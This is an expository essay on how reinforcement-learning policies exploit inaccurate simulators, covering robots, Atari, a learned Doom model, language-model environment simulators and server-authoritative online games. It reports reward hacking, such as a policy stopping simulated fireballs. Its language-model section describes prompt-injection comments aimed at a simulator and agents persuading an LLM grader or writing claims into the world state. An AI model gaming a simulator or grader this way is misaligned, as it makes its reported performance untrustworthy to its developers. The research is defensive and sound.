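Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this bias for *domain randomisation*. In this method developers train a policy on many copies of the simulator with different masses, friction and delays, so that it doesn't come to rely on one wrong value. If they draw n copies at random and choose the policy with the best average score on them, the bias is

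b = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

Here θ is the policy's settings, ξ is one random draw of the physical parameters, and J(θ, ξ) is the policy's score with those parameters. Ĵₙ is the average score over the n copies, and E is the average over random draws. The first term is the best score developers can expect to see, and the second is the best average score any one policy can achieve over the whole range of physics. The bias can't be negative, because on any set of n copies the best score is at least as high as the score of the policy that is best overall.

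Drawing more copies reduces the bias, but sometimes only slowly. Muratore and colleagues imagine a person in a catapult that points straight up, on either Mars or Venus. The person doesn't know which planet, wants to fly as low as possible, and can choose only how far to stretch the spring. With 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was still about 0.91 metres.

They also turned the idea into a rule for when to stop training. They trained a candidate policy on one set of copies and several reference policies on other sets, then measured how much better each reference policy did than the candidate on the copies used to train that reference policy. If the gap was too large, they started again with more copies. This method takes a lot of computing, and it estimates the loss only for physics within the range they sampled.

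### Reversed rankings

Overrating a policy does no harm if that policy is still the best one available. The harm comes when the simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, which is what *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* means by an exploitable model. With J for real value and Ĵ for simulated value, a reversed pair is two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists if the set of available policies contains some policy and every policy that differs from it by a small change in action probabilities. The two exceptions are when every policy has the same value in the simulator or in the real task, and when the simulator ranks all the policies exactly as the real world does.

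If a small change to a policy raises its simulated value and lowers its real value, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. To avoid this, the same small changes must be improvements in both the simulation and the real world, at every policy in the set. The paper shows that the two complete rankings must then be identical, so a simulator with a slightly different ranking has a reversed pair somewhere.

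Training well doesn't avoid the problem, because the result also holds if the set includes only policies within a small margin of the best. The theorem may not strictly cover a small neural network, which can have too few parameters to change its behaviour in each state separately. But smaller sets of policies have no general guarantee of safety either, and the paper gives a counterexample with a finite set.

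### The safe horizon

The theorem doesn't give the size of the reversal, which may be too small to matter. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε in both worlds, in opposite directions. This requires the simulator's errors on the two policies to add up to more than 2ε, so it can't happen if its error on each policy is ε or less.

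Lobel and Parr's formula gives the largest possible misjudgement. Setting that equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is set to 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error δ of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold, so 1,001 steps would need an error of one in a million.

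These figures are hard to apply to a real robot. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's joints can take any angle in a range. The guarantee is also based on the worst case, the largest error anywhere in the simulator, even in states that no sensible policy would visit. Going beyond the safe horizon therefore doesn't mean that a serious reversal exists.

The definition of δ also ignores how far off a prediction is. If a real crate always stops one grid square beyond where the simulator puts it, δ is 1, the same as if it stopped on the other side of the warehouse. The safe horizon is then two steps, although a one-square error might not affect which policy is best.

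Policies trained in simulation often work on real robots. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 system that learns humanoid walking for a real robot in 15 minutes, and a robot that outplayed elite table tennis players in 2026. Developers get such results by making the simulator more accurate, by training policies that tolerate its errors, or both. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls the first approach cumbersome and often impossible, and says the second can make the policy perform worse.

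### Measuring the robot

The most direct way to improve a simulator is *system identification*, which means choosing its parameters to match measurements of the real machine. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) applied it to robot motors in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*. They sent a motor a series of position commands and recorded how the joint moved, then gave a simulated motor the same commands and adjusted its parameters until the two motions matched. Their version of the MuJoCo simulator can calculate how changing each parameter would affect the mismatch. With this information, fitting three parameters took about a minute and a half. A search without it was just as fast, but would be impractical for the neural motor model they also fitted, which has about 1,200 parameters.

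Researchers trained two policies for a small walking robot called miniPi, one using the simulator's default values for motor inertia, friction and damping, and the other using values fitted to the real robot. Each policy then controlled the real robot for ten seven-second runs. With the policy trained on default values, the robot walked 1.12 metres on average and turned 109 degrees away from its heading. With the other policy, it walked 1.64 metres and turned 27 degrees. The benefit over careful tuning by hand is probably smaller, because nobody had tuned the default values for this robot.

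Fitting a simulator to recordings of a robot can't reproduce effects that the model leaves out, such as a battery losing voltage or a motor behaving differently as it warms up. Kovalev and colleagues treat the fitted numbers as settings that make the simulator behave correctly, and don't claim that each one is the robot's true friction or inertia. One wrong number may therefore compensate for another, and the simulator could stop matching the robot in movements unlike those in the recordings.

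### Learning how the motors behave

If nobody can write a good formula for a motor's behaviour, a neural network can learn it from recordings. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for the four-legged robot ANYmal, whose motors drive the joints through springs. They simulated the body and the ground with ordinary physics, and trained a network to predict the torque each joint would produce after a command. A policy trained in this simulator to follow speed commands had an average speed error of 2.2 percent on the real robot, slightly more than in simulation. Another policy, trained separately to run fast, beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25 percent.

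That method needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. Schneider and colleagues worked with PAMY2, a four-jointed arm moved by air-powered artificial muscles that pull on tendons. Their network also predicts torques, but they trained it by feeding its torques into a physics simulator and comparing the resulting joint positions with the real ones. With about 1.4 hours of random arm movements as training data, the resulting model was more accurate than a conventional one with 37 fitted parameters. Policies trained entirely in simulation could reach for targets, catch a ball on a string in a cup, and return table tennis balls on the real arm. Each task was tested in 100 trials. For reaching, 33 minutes of recordings worked as well as the full set.

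A network like this is only reliable near its training data, and a policy may score well by moving in ways that the data doesn't cover. To guard against this, Schneider and colleagues trained five networks, chose one at random for each simulation step, and penalised the policy for movements on which the networks' predictions differed. They also penalised sudden changes in the commands. When they weakened this penalty, the policies became jerky and did worse on the real arm in all three tasks, because the training data contained mostly smooth movements. Removing the penalty for differing predictions worsened performance in table tennis but had mixed effects on the other tasks. The arm's tendons also stretch with use, so the researchers have to collect new data and retrain the networks periodically.

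A modeling method that works on one robot may not work on another. In 2025, Fey and colleagues trained a motor model by reinforcement learning, without torque sensors, and used it to transfer fast whole-body movements to a real robot. When Schneider and colleagues adapted the method to PAMY2, it failed to capture how the robot's muscles behave, even after they tried 200 combinations of settings.

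Engineers can also change the robot to match the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) describes a controller that makes real motors respond like the simulator's idealised ones. The researchers used it to transfer policies, without further training, to a seven-jointed arm, a robot with wheeled legs and a walking humanoid. The controller removes errors in the motors' response, but not other errors in the simulation, such as a floor with the wrong friction.

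### Randomising the physics

Domain randomisation doesn't require an accurate value for every parameter. Muratore and colleagues tested it on two laboratory machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator, with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, where each policy had 40 trials with the plate or 10 with the pole, they succeeded in only two plate trials and no pole trials. Policies trained with randomised physics mostly worked on the real machines without extra training.

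The developer has to choose the ranges, and the real machine may lie outside them. If the ranges are very wide, a policy that must cope with both ice and rubber may learn to move slowly on every surface. Automatic domain randomisation starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of the field, OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

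Randomisation can't correct a mistake that every copy of the simulator shares. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, for example, making the can ten times heavier barely changed how often it flew out of the basket in PhysX. Leaving motor behaviour out of the simulator causes a similar problem. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a 2018 project in which randomised physics was not enough to make a four-legged robot walk. The researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

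### Adding the right amount of noise

Domain randomisation is older than deep learning, as *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) points out, but early versions mostly did not vary the simulator's parameters. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors of Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They evolved neural networks in simulation to steer it around obstacles or towards a lamp, with either no noise, the amount they had measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. They then ran the networks on the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation on a scale out of 10.

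| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure is the average of only five networks, and the researchers scored them by eye. But the individual failures show why the amount of noise mattered. One network trained without noise learned to circle the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where the network ignored its sensors.

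Too much noise also led to evolved networks that relied on it. One lamp-seeking network drove forward only when its left and right sensors both gave strong enough readings. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too weak, but the simulation's doubled noise often pushed them high enough by chance. The real sensors were steadier, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

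### Worlds that are too predictable

Atari games reward exact repetition even more than Khepera's noiseless arena did. The original console had no source of randomness, and its emulator reproduces this accurately, so the same joystick moves from the same start always lead to the same result. This repeatability is a fidelity error if researchers use the games to represent settings where an agent has to react to what it sees, because those settings seldom repeat exactly.

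*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a game-playing program called the Brute. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried as a branching tree, along with the score each one earned. Because the games have no randomness, it needs to try a move only once at a given point to know the result. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally makes a random move, in case that leads to something better. It never learns to recognise an enemy or a ball, yet in an earlier comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

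Machado and colleagues responded with *sticky actions*. On each frame, there is a 0.25 probability that the emulator repeats the previous frame's action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, it takes effect immediately 75 percent of the time, one frame late about 19 percent of the time, and later in the remaining cases. A memorised sequence of actions soon stops matching what is happening in the game, but an agent that reacts to the screen can adjust.

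They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

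When the games had no randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. After sticky actions added randomness, the Brute lost most of its score on every game, while DQN's scores changed little.

Other kinds of randomness were less suitable. Starting each game after a random number of idle frames stops the simplest memorised sequences from working, but everything after the start remains predictable, and programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones can penalise an agent that plays well, as in Q*bert, where one wrong hop can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful agent can stop choosing to hop before it reaches the edge, and the repeated hops will probably end in time.

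*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for research on such agents, turned sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores in its tests, but Rainbow, a newer learning algorithm, still scored higher than DQN.

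## Worlds simulated by neural networks and language models

A neural network trained on recordings can replace a simulator's whole transition rule, not just its model of a robot's motors. Like the learned motor models, the network is reliable only in situations similar to those in its recordings. Training a policy in the simulated world tends to lead it away from those situations, because the policy earns reward wherever the network's errors are in its favour.

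### A learned copy of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player earns one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers built the simulator in four steps:

1. They recorded the frames and actions of a player that moved at random.
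2. They trained one network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers.
3. They trained a second network, with a memory of earlier steps, to predict the next list from the current list and the action. It also predicted whether the player would die.
4. They gave the second network the same interface as a Gym world, so that a policy could call `step` on it as it would on the real game.

A neural network that learns to simulate a world from recordings always predicts from a real frame during training. When it runs the simulation, its input is its own last prediction, so an error in one step becomes part of the input for the next.

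The policy learned to move in a way that, in some episodes, kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy made it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither tactic works in the real game. The policy used only permitted actions, so this was simulator exploitation.

Ha and Schmidhuber point to two causes. The policy had moved into situations unlike those in the recordings, where the network's predictions were wrong. The policy also received the network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The policy couldn't write to that memory, but it could learn which movements steered the memory into a state where no fireball appeared.

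The remedy was to add randomness. The network assigns a probability to each of a range of possible next frames, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often the simulator draws an unlikely frame.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
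| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived almost to the limit in the simulator but did slightly worse than random moves in the real game. Shooting is probably never a monster's most likely action in a given frame, which may be why the policy could prevent it so reliably. More randomness made the trick unreliable, but too much lowered the real score again, as doubled noise did with the Khepera robot. The researchers had to use the real game to find that 1.15 was the best temperature, because the simulator's scores didn't show it.

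### A robot that never fell in the recordings

Singh's audit of the neural network simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D shows what happens when recordings leave out failure. The released recording contains 200 seconds of simulated motion, in which the robot trots on flat ground and never falls. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three copies on this recording, and trained a policy inside each. At most 0.2 percent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a hand-built MuJoCo physics model of the robot, they fell in all 80 episodes.

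The network also has to predict when an episode ends in a fall, but the recording contained no falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave the three simulators the true motion leading up to a real fall, they predicted a fall within the next fifth of a second in at most 12 percent of cases. The policies produced states and commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded ones as those of the original authors' policy.

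The rewards inside the simulators were misleading too. The three policies that always fell earned between 3.79 and 5.13 in simulation. A policy trained in the originally released network earned only 2.07 in that network but fell in just 10 percent of physics episodes. A developer who chose the policy with the highest simulated reward would have chosen one that always fell. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this kind of reversed ranking is almost unavoidable.

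### Better predictions did not ensure walking

Developers often check a learned simulator by how well it predicts the next step. Singh found that this check favours the wrong training method. A network trained only on true inputs had 10 percent less error one step ahead than a network trained on eight steps of its own predictions, but five times as much error at 368 steps, or about seven seconds. Training on its own predictions had taught the second network to damp errors that the first network amplified.

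Simulators that predicted more accurately over longer periods weren't necessarily better for training policies either. Singh generated 6 million steps of new data in the physics model, including falls and random motion, and used it to train more simulators from scratch. The best one predicted the physics more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the original study's policy inside it, the robot fell in 39 percent of imagined episodes, compared with none in the released network. No simulator trained from scratch produced a policy that walked. Singh later traced part of the problem to two mistakes in training these simulators, so better-built ones might have done well.

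The other test started from the released network, which produced walking policies that often fell. Singh trained it a little further on data from the physics model and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted the physics model better than the original network did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this.

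Singh doesn't know why. One likely reason is that these errors were measured along the motion of a robot that walks well, while a policy in training spends much of its time moving in other ways. Running a trusted policy inside each simulator was a better check and took little compute. It ranked the original network and its 18 copies in nearly the same order as the quality of the policies they produced. But this check requires a policy that already works, and it may only have measured how much each copy differed from the original.

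The audit tested only one robot with one gait, in a physics model that Singh built, and used no hardware. It shows that accurate prediction can fail to produce a walking policy, but not how often that happens with other robots.

### Short runs and penalties for disagreement

One defence is to keep imagined runs short. The developer starts the simulator from a recorded state, lets the policy act for a limited number of steps, and starts again from another recorded state. Errors then have less time to build up, and each restart returns the policy to familiar states. How short the runs must be depends on the network. In Singh's tests, the network trained only on true inputs was doing worse after 29 steps than a forecast that nothing would change. But short runs miss slow consequences, such as a stumble that leads to a fall after the run has stopped.

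Another defence is the penalty that Schneider and colleagues used for their robot arm, which lowers the policy's reward when several networks disagree about what happens next. The networks all learned from the same recordings, so they should agree about situations the recordings cover, but their predictions usually diverge elsewhere because they had no data to match.

The simulator that Singh audited uses five outputs of one network instead of separate networks. Disagreement among the outputs was a good indicator of which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error at 100 steps. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within the spread of the five predictions, whereas about 68 percent would have if that spread were a correct standard deviation.

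The five outputs share most of one network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also averages the five predictions after every step and uses that average as the next input for all five, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each output continue from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within their spread rose to 33 percent.

The understatement grew over the run, and the multiple needed to correct it rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. The developer therefore can't fix it by multiplying the penalty by a constant, because no single penalty is right throughout a run. A penalty that is too strong causes a different failure. In one of the simulators trained on 6 million steps, the penalty for disagreement was so large that the policy learned to end each episode immediately, and average episode length fell from 228 steps to 1.

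### Training the simulator against the policy

Penalties keep a policy away from the simulator's errors without correcting them. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) instead look for the errors a policy could exploit and train the simulator to remove them. They point out that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

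They treat training as a game between the simulator and an opposing policy. With V_real(π) for the real value of a policy π and V_sim(π) for its simulated value, the aim is

min over simulators of [ max over π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ]

The opponent looks for the policy that the simulator misjudges most, and the simulator changes to make that misjudgement smaller. Searching all policies for the worst case is impractical, so Dann and colleagues prove a limit that is easier to work with:

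max over π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ γL × max over π of E(π)

E(π) is the total one-step prediction error that policy π meets in the real setting, with later errors discounted by γ as rewards are. L is a limit on how sharply a policy's value can change between neighbouring states. Finding the policy with the largest E(π) is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error. Their method repeats four steps:

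1. Take a batch of real transitions from the data collected so far.
2. Train a *critic*, a network that learns to give real next states higher scores than predicted ones.
3. Adjust the simulator so that the critic finds less difference.
4. Send a policy into the real setting, with a reward for reaching places where the critic finds large errors, and add what it records to the data.

In a simple test, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall where a strong wind blew. The initial data included little from the gap. The critic found large errors there, later rounds collected data from it, and the simulator learned the wind's effect.

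In five control tasks, the method reduced errors in the most sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The higher average error is worth accepting if behavior in the sensitive region determines which policy performs best.

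Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. On four tasks, these policies came close to the best possible score in the original setting, while those from a conventionally trained simulator failed on three. The conventional simulator differed in how it learned and how its data was collected, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

The "real" setting in these experiments was a physics simulation, where the opposing policy could take a million steps without risk. On a real ANYmal D, an opponent looking for prediction errors would soon make the robot fall. This would provide the data that Singh's recording lacked, but the falls could cause costly damage. The limit is also loose when a small change in state makes a large difference, such as when a robot is about to tip over, because L is then large.

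### Checking a plan against its own predictions

Some agents use a learned simulator while they act. A *planner* tries out many sequences of actions in the simulator and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A longer search should give a better plan, but it also gives the planner more chances to find a plan that looks good only because of an error in the simulator.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this on a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance from the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After 11 rounds, the planner's best plan solved 56 percent of problems. After 30 rounds it solved only 39 percent, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The final plan failed on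 about half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The predicted cost was almost useless for telling failed plans from good ones, because the planner had already selected plans with a low predicted cost. Tian and colleagues therefore check whether a plan contradicts its predicted result. They train a small extra network on the recordings to infer what the agent did between two successive states. During planning, this network infers the actions from the predicted states, and any mismatch with the planned actions adds to the cost. They call this the *round-trip check*.

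Suppose a plan's moves add up to 10 units to the right, but the predicted states look like the result of only 6. The check penalises the difference of 4. It compares totals because these simulators predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five moves lead to the same place.

With the check, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 percent, and planning took at most 3.1 percent longer. With a penalty for disagreement among five networks instead, success was 61 percent. The check also raised success from 64 to 79 percent on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. When the agent could stop and plan again, the check still helped on the cube task but made almost no difference on Wall.

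The check is worth adding only to planners whose long searches often spoil good plans. On six combinations of simulator, task and planner where this rarely happened, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 percent. On Wall, the underlying fault was in the training data, which recorded the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. Training the simulator further on corrected positions raised success to 82 percent without the check.

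### Language models that play the world

A language model can simulate a text-based setting, such as a customer, a software tool or a whole office system. The developer describes the setting in a prompt, and the model writes what the agent sees after each action. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to act as the environment and to write the human user's next message when the agent is waiting for one. Another prompt instructs a model to give a score of 0 or 1 at the end.

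This saves developers from building each tool. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, agents trained on a model's simulated replies did better on a set of office tasks than agents trained in the real software. The survey suggests that the simulated replies were more consistent. It also describes a recurring failure called *hallucination drift*, in which the agent explores situations the simulator never learned about and the replies stop resembling any real system.

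Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested how well seven language models predict one step of a simulated tool. Each model received the complete state, the agent's call and the tool's program code, and had to give both the tool's reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers. When nothing in the state should change, the models got the state right in 97 to 100 percent of cases. When something should change, accuracy fell sharply, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2:

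| Changes to the state | Reply correct (%) | State correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 100 |
| 1 or 2 | 80 | 22 |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 to 12 | 26 | 4 |

The gap between the two columns matters most for the agent. A simulated shop might confirm an order without taking the item out of stock, and the agent would not notice until much later, if at all. The test is strict, since one wrong value counts as a failure and some values, such as the current time, may be impossible to predict. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off. But they received the full state at every step, while many similar simulators must infer it from the conversation so far.

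Language models also tend to predict success. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested two models trained to simulate terminals, Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 deliberately awkward command-line scripts. Seventy-five of the scripts ran out of time or memory when the researchers executed them. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct exit code, which shows whether a program succeeded, for 49 percent of these scripts, and Code World Model did so for 1 percent. Both did far better on scripts that finished normally. An agent trained in such a world could earn reward for programs that would never finish on a real computer.

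### When the agent's words become facts

Suppose a language model simulates the warehouse, and the conversation is the only record of how many crates have arrived. The robot sends the action "Push the crate east, which brings the count to 40." A conventional simulator would carry out the push and ignore the rest, but a language model generates its reply from text that now includes the claim, so it may well reply that the bay holds 40 crates. The count of 40 then appears in the simulator's output too, and there is no separate record to check it against.

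In a world simulated by a language model, the conversation is the world state, and the harness adds each of the agent's messages to it before the model runs. This makes it hard to separate a permitted action from a direct write to the world state. An instruction in a message can change that state, just as a claim can, if the simulator follows text that it should have treated only as part of the scene.

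Imgrund and colleagues tested Qwen-AgentWorld and Code World Model on 100 scripts that contained instructions aimed at the simulator. One script had comments with an instruction to report an error whatever the calculation gave. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct output, 53, while Code World Model reported the error. Across all the scripts, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right output for 96 percent and Code World Model for 55 percent.

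Many of Code World Model's mistakes probably had other causes, since it did even worse on every other kind of script. Qwen-AgentWorld's high score suggests that training a model specifically to simulate makes it harder to distract. But a simulator can safely ignore comments, since they don't affect how a script runs. It has to account for what an agent tells a simulated customer or manager, because a real person would respond to it.

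Persuasion is harder to measure. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), the simulator is a language model that reads an agent's written plan and records which actions from a fixed list it contains. The researchers tested whether agents had learned to exploit the rules of the simulated society or just the simulator's biases. They gave the agent's model 441 pairs of plans, and it couldn't reliably pick the plan in each pair that had scored. Human annotators also accepted 79 of 92 of the simulator's judgements about actions.

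This is some evidence against simple persuasion. But training can reinforce a phrase that happens to work even if the agent can't identify it when asked, just as the Doom policy didn't need a theory of how fireballs work.

### Keeping the facts in a database

A safer design takes the facts out of the conversation. The simulator then handles each action in four steps:

1. An ordinary program accepts only certain calls, such as a request to push a crate or refund an order.
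2. The program checks the request against its rules and the database, then makes the change or refuses it.
3. The language model receives the result and puts it into words for the agent.
4. At the end, the grader reads the database and ignores the conversation.

In this version of the warehouse, the remark about 40 crates matches no permitted call, so the count doesn't change. The language model might still treat the remark as true and tell the agent that the count is 40. That could confuse the agent, but it wouldn't raise the score. The results from Liu and colleagues also support this division of work, because the models only produce the wording, which they handled fairly well, and a program makes the state changes.

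The disadvantage is that developers must write a program for every tool, which is why they turned to language models. The agent can also do only what the programmers anticipated, and mock services have their own fidelity problems. The database protects the facts only if the agent can't reach it by another route. If a language model still gives the final score after reading the conversation, a persuasive agent can influence that model instead.

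A simulated customer can't be reduced to a database, because what the customer says next depends on the conversation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to exploit a simulated customer. The researchers trained two agents, each with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the model's temperature to 0.1 for one agent, which made the customer's replies predictable, and to 1.0 for the other, which made them varied. The agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards in training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent trained on varied replies performed better, much as the noisier version of Doom had produced better players of the real game.

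## How online games keep players from changing the game state

Keeping the facts in a database that the agent can't edit is an old idea in online games. Many players want to cheat, and they can change any software on their own computers, including their copy of the game. Developers therefore had to find ways to protect the world state from them.

### Why the player's machine cannot protect the state

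Suppose the *client*, the copy of the game on a player's machine, stores the player's health as a number in memory. The developer can encrypt the number, move it around or add code that checks it for changes. But the machine must also hold the decryption key and the checking code, and the player can read or alter those too. Yan and Randell (2005), in *A Systematic Classification of Cheating in Online Games*, call this misplaced trust. They expect attempts to disguise the client's code to fail ultimately, "because they try to protect the wrong thing".

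An *authoritative server* keeps the real state on a machine the developer controls. The client sends only inputs, the server runs the transition rule, and the client draws the result. Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)* describes a player who sets their health to 10,000 percent on their own machine but still dies in the next attack, because their health on the server is only 10 percent.

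*Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization* (Bernier, 2001) lists the main contents of an input message in the shooting game Half-Life: how many milliseconds the input covers, which way the player is looking, how fast they want to move in each direction, and which buttons they are holding. The server works out positions and ammunition from these. Bernier considered letting each client report where its player was and whom they had shot, as some military simulators do. That works if every machine is trustworthy, but he rejected it for Half-Life because of cheating.

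### Prediction and correction

A game feels slow if the player has to wait for a server to process every input. If a message takes 50 milliseconds each way, a player who presses a key sees nothing happen for a tenth of a second. To avoid this delay, the client runs the movement code itself and immediately shows the predicted position.

The server's replies describe an earlier state of the game, so the client can't simply copy them. In an example from Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part II)*, a reply takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, and each move of one square takes 100. A player at x = 10 presses the right arrow twice, and the client shows x = 12 before the first reply arrives with x = 11. If the client copied that reply, the character would jump back a square, then forward again when the next reply came.

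To prevent this, the client numbers its inputs and keeps a copy of each, and the server includes in its reply the number of the last input it processed. The correction then has three steps:

1. The client sets its position to the server's value, x = 11.
2. It discards its copy of input 1, which the server has processed.
3. It applies input 2 again and gets x = 12, so nothing moves on the screen.

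If a door had closed in the character's path, the server's next reply would still have x = 11, but with input 2 processed. The client would have no inputs left to apply, so it would move the character back to the door. A hacked client can ignore the correction and draw the character anywhere, but this changes only the cheater's own screen.

### Checking a move

Some games let the client report the player's new position and have the server check only that the move is plausible. *Dealing with latency*, part of the Unity game engine's documentation, calls this soft validation. If players can run at 5 metres per second and the server updates the world every 50 milliseconds, a player can move at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 metres per update, and the server rejects any longer move.

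| Move reported for one update | Distance check only | Distance and collision checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m along a corridor | Refused | Refused |
| 0.2 m along a corridor | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.2 m through a thin wall | Accepted | Refused |
| 0.2 m straight up into the air | Accepted | Accepted |

The last row needs another check, for gravity and jumping. Each added check brings the validation closer to the game's full movement code, so a developer may as well run that code on the server.

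The Unreal game engine checks players' movements on the server. According to Epic Games' *Understanding Networked Movement in the Character Movement Component for Unreal Engine*, the server takes the player's inputs and simulates the move from the player's position in its own copy of the world, whatever starting point the client used. It then compares the result with the position the client reported and sends a correction if the difference exceeds a set tolerance. A player who claims to have passed through a wall goes back to where the simulated move stopped.

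A server has to check time as well as distance. Each input message in Half-Life includes the length of time it covers, so a client could report 100 milliseconds of running every 50 milliseconds. Each move would be within the speed limit, but the player would run at twice the normal speed. Unreal's server prevents this by using its own clock for most of its timing.

The server needs more information about the client to handle shooting. Because of the delay, players see each other where they were a moment ago. With 100 milliseconds of delay, someone shooting at a runner who covers 500 units a second would have to aim 50 units ahead. To avoid this, Half-Life's server moves the other players back to where the shooter saw them, tests the shot, and returns them to their current positions. A player can therefore die just after running behind a corner. The client reports part of the delay used in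 this calculation, so if the server accepted any value, a cheater could choose how far back to move the other players.

### Lockstep play

A server uses a lot of network capacity if it has to send the position of every soldier in a large battle. Bettner and Terrano (2001), in *1500 Archers on a 28.8*, describe how they avoided this in Age of Empires, a strategy game for up to eight players on slow modems. Sending each unit's position and condition would have limited the game to about 250 moving units. They instead had every machine run the whole simulation and exchange only the players' commands, an arrangement called *lockstep*:

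1. A player orders some archers to attack during turn 1000, and the order goes to every machine.
2. All the machines carry out the order in turn 1002, which gives the message time to arrive. A turn usually lasts 200 milliseconds.
3. Each machine computes the new state from the same commands, using the same sequence of random numbers.
4. The machines compare *checksums*, short numbers computed from their copies of the state. If the checksums differ, the game stops as "out of sync".

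The delay was acceptable because players of such games did not notice delays of up to 250 milliseconds.

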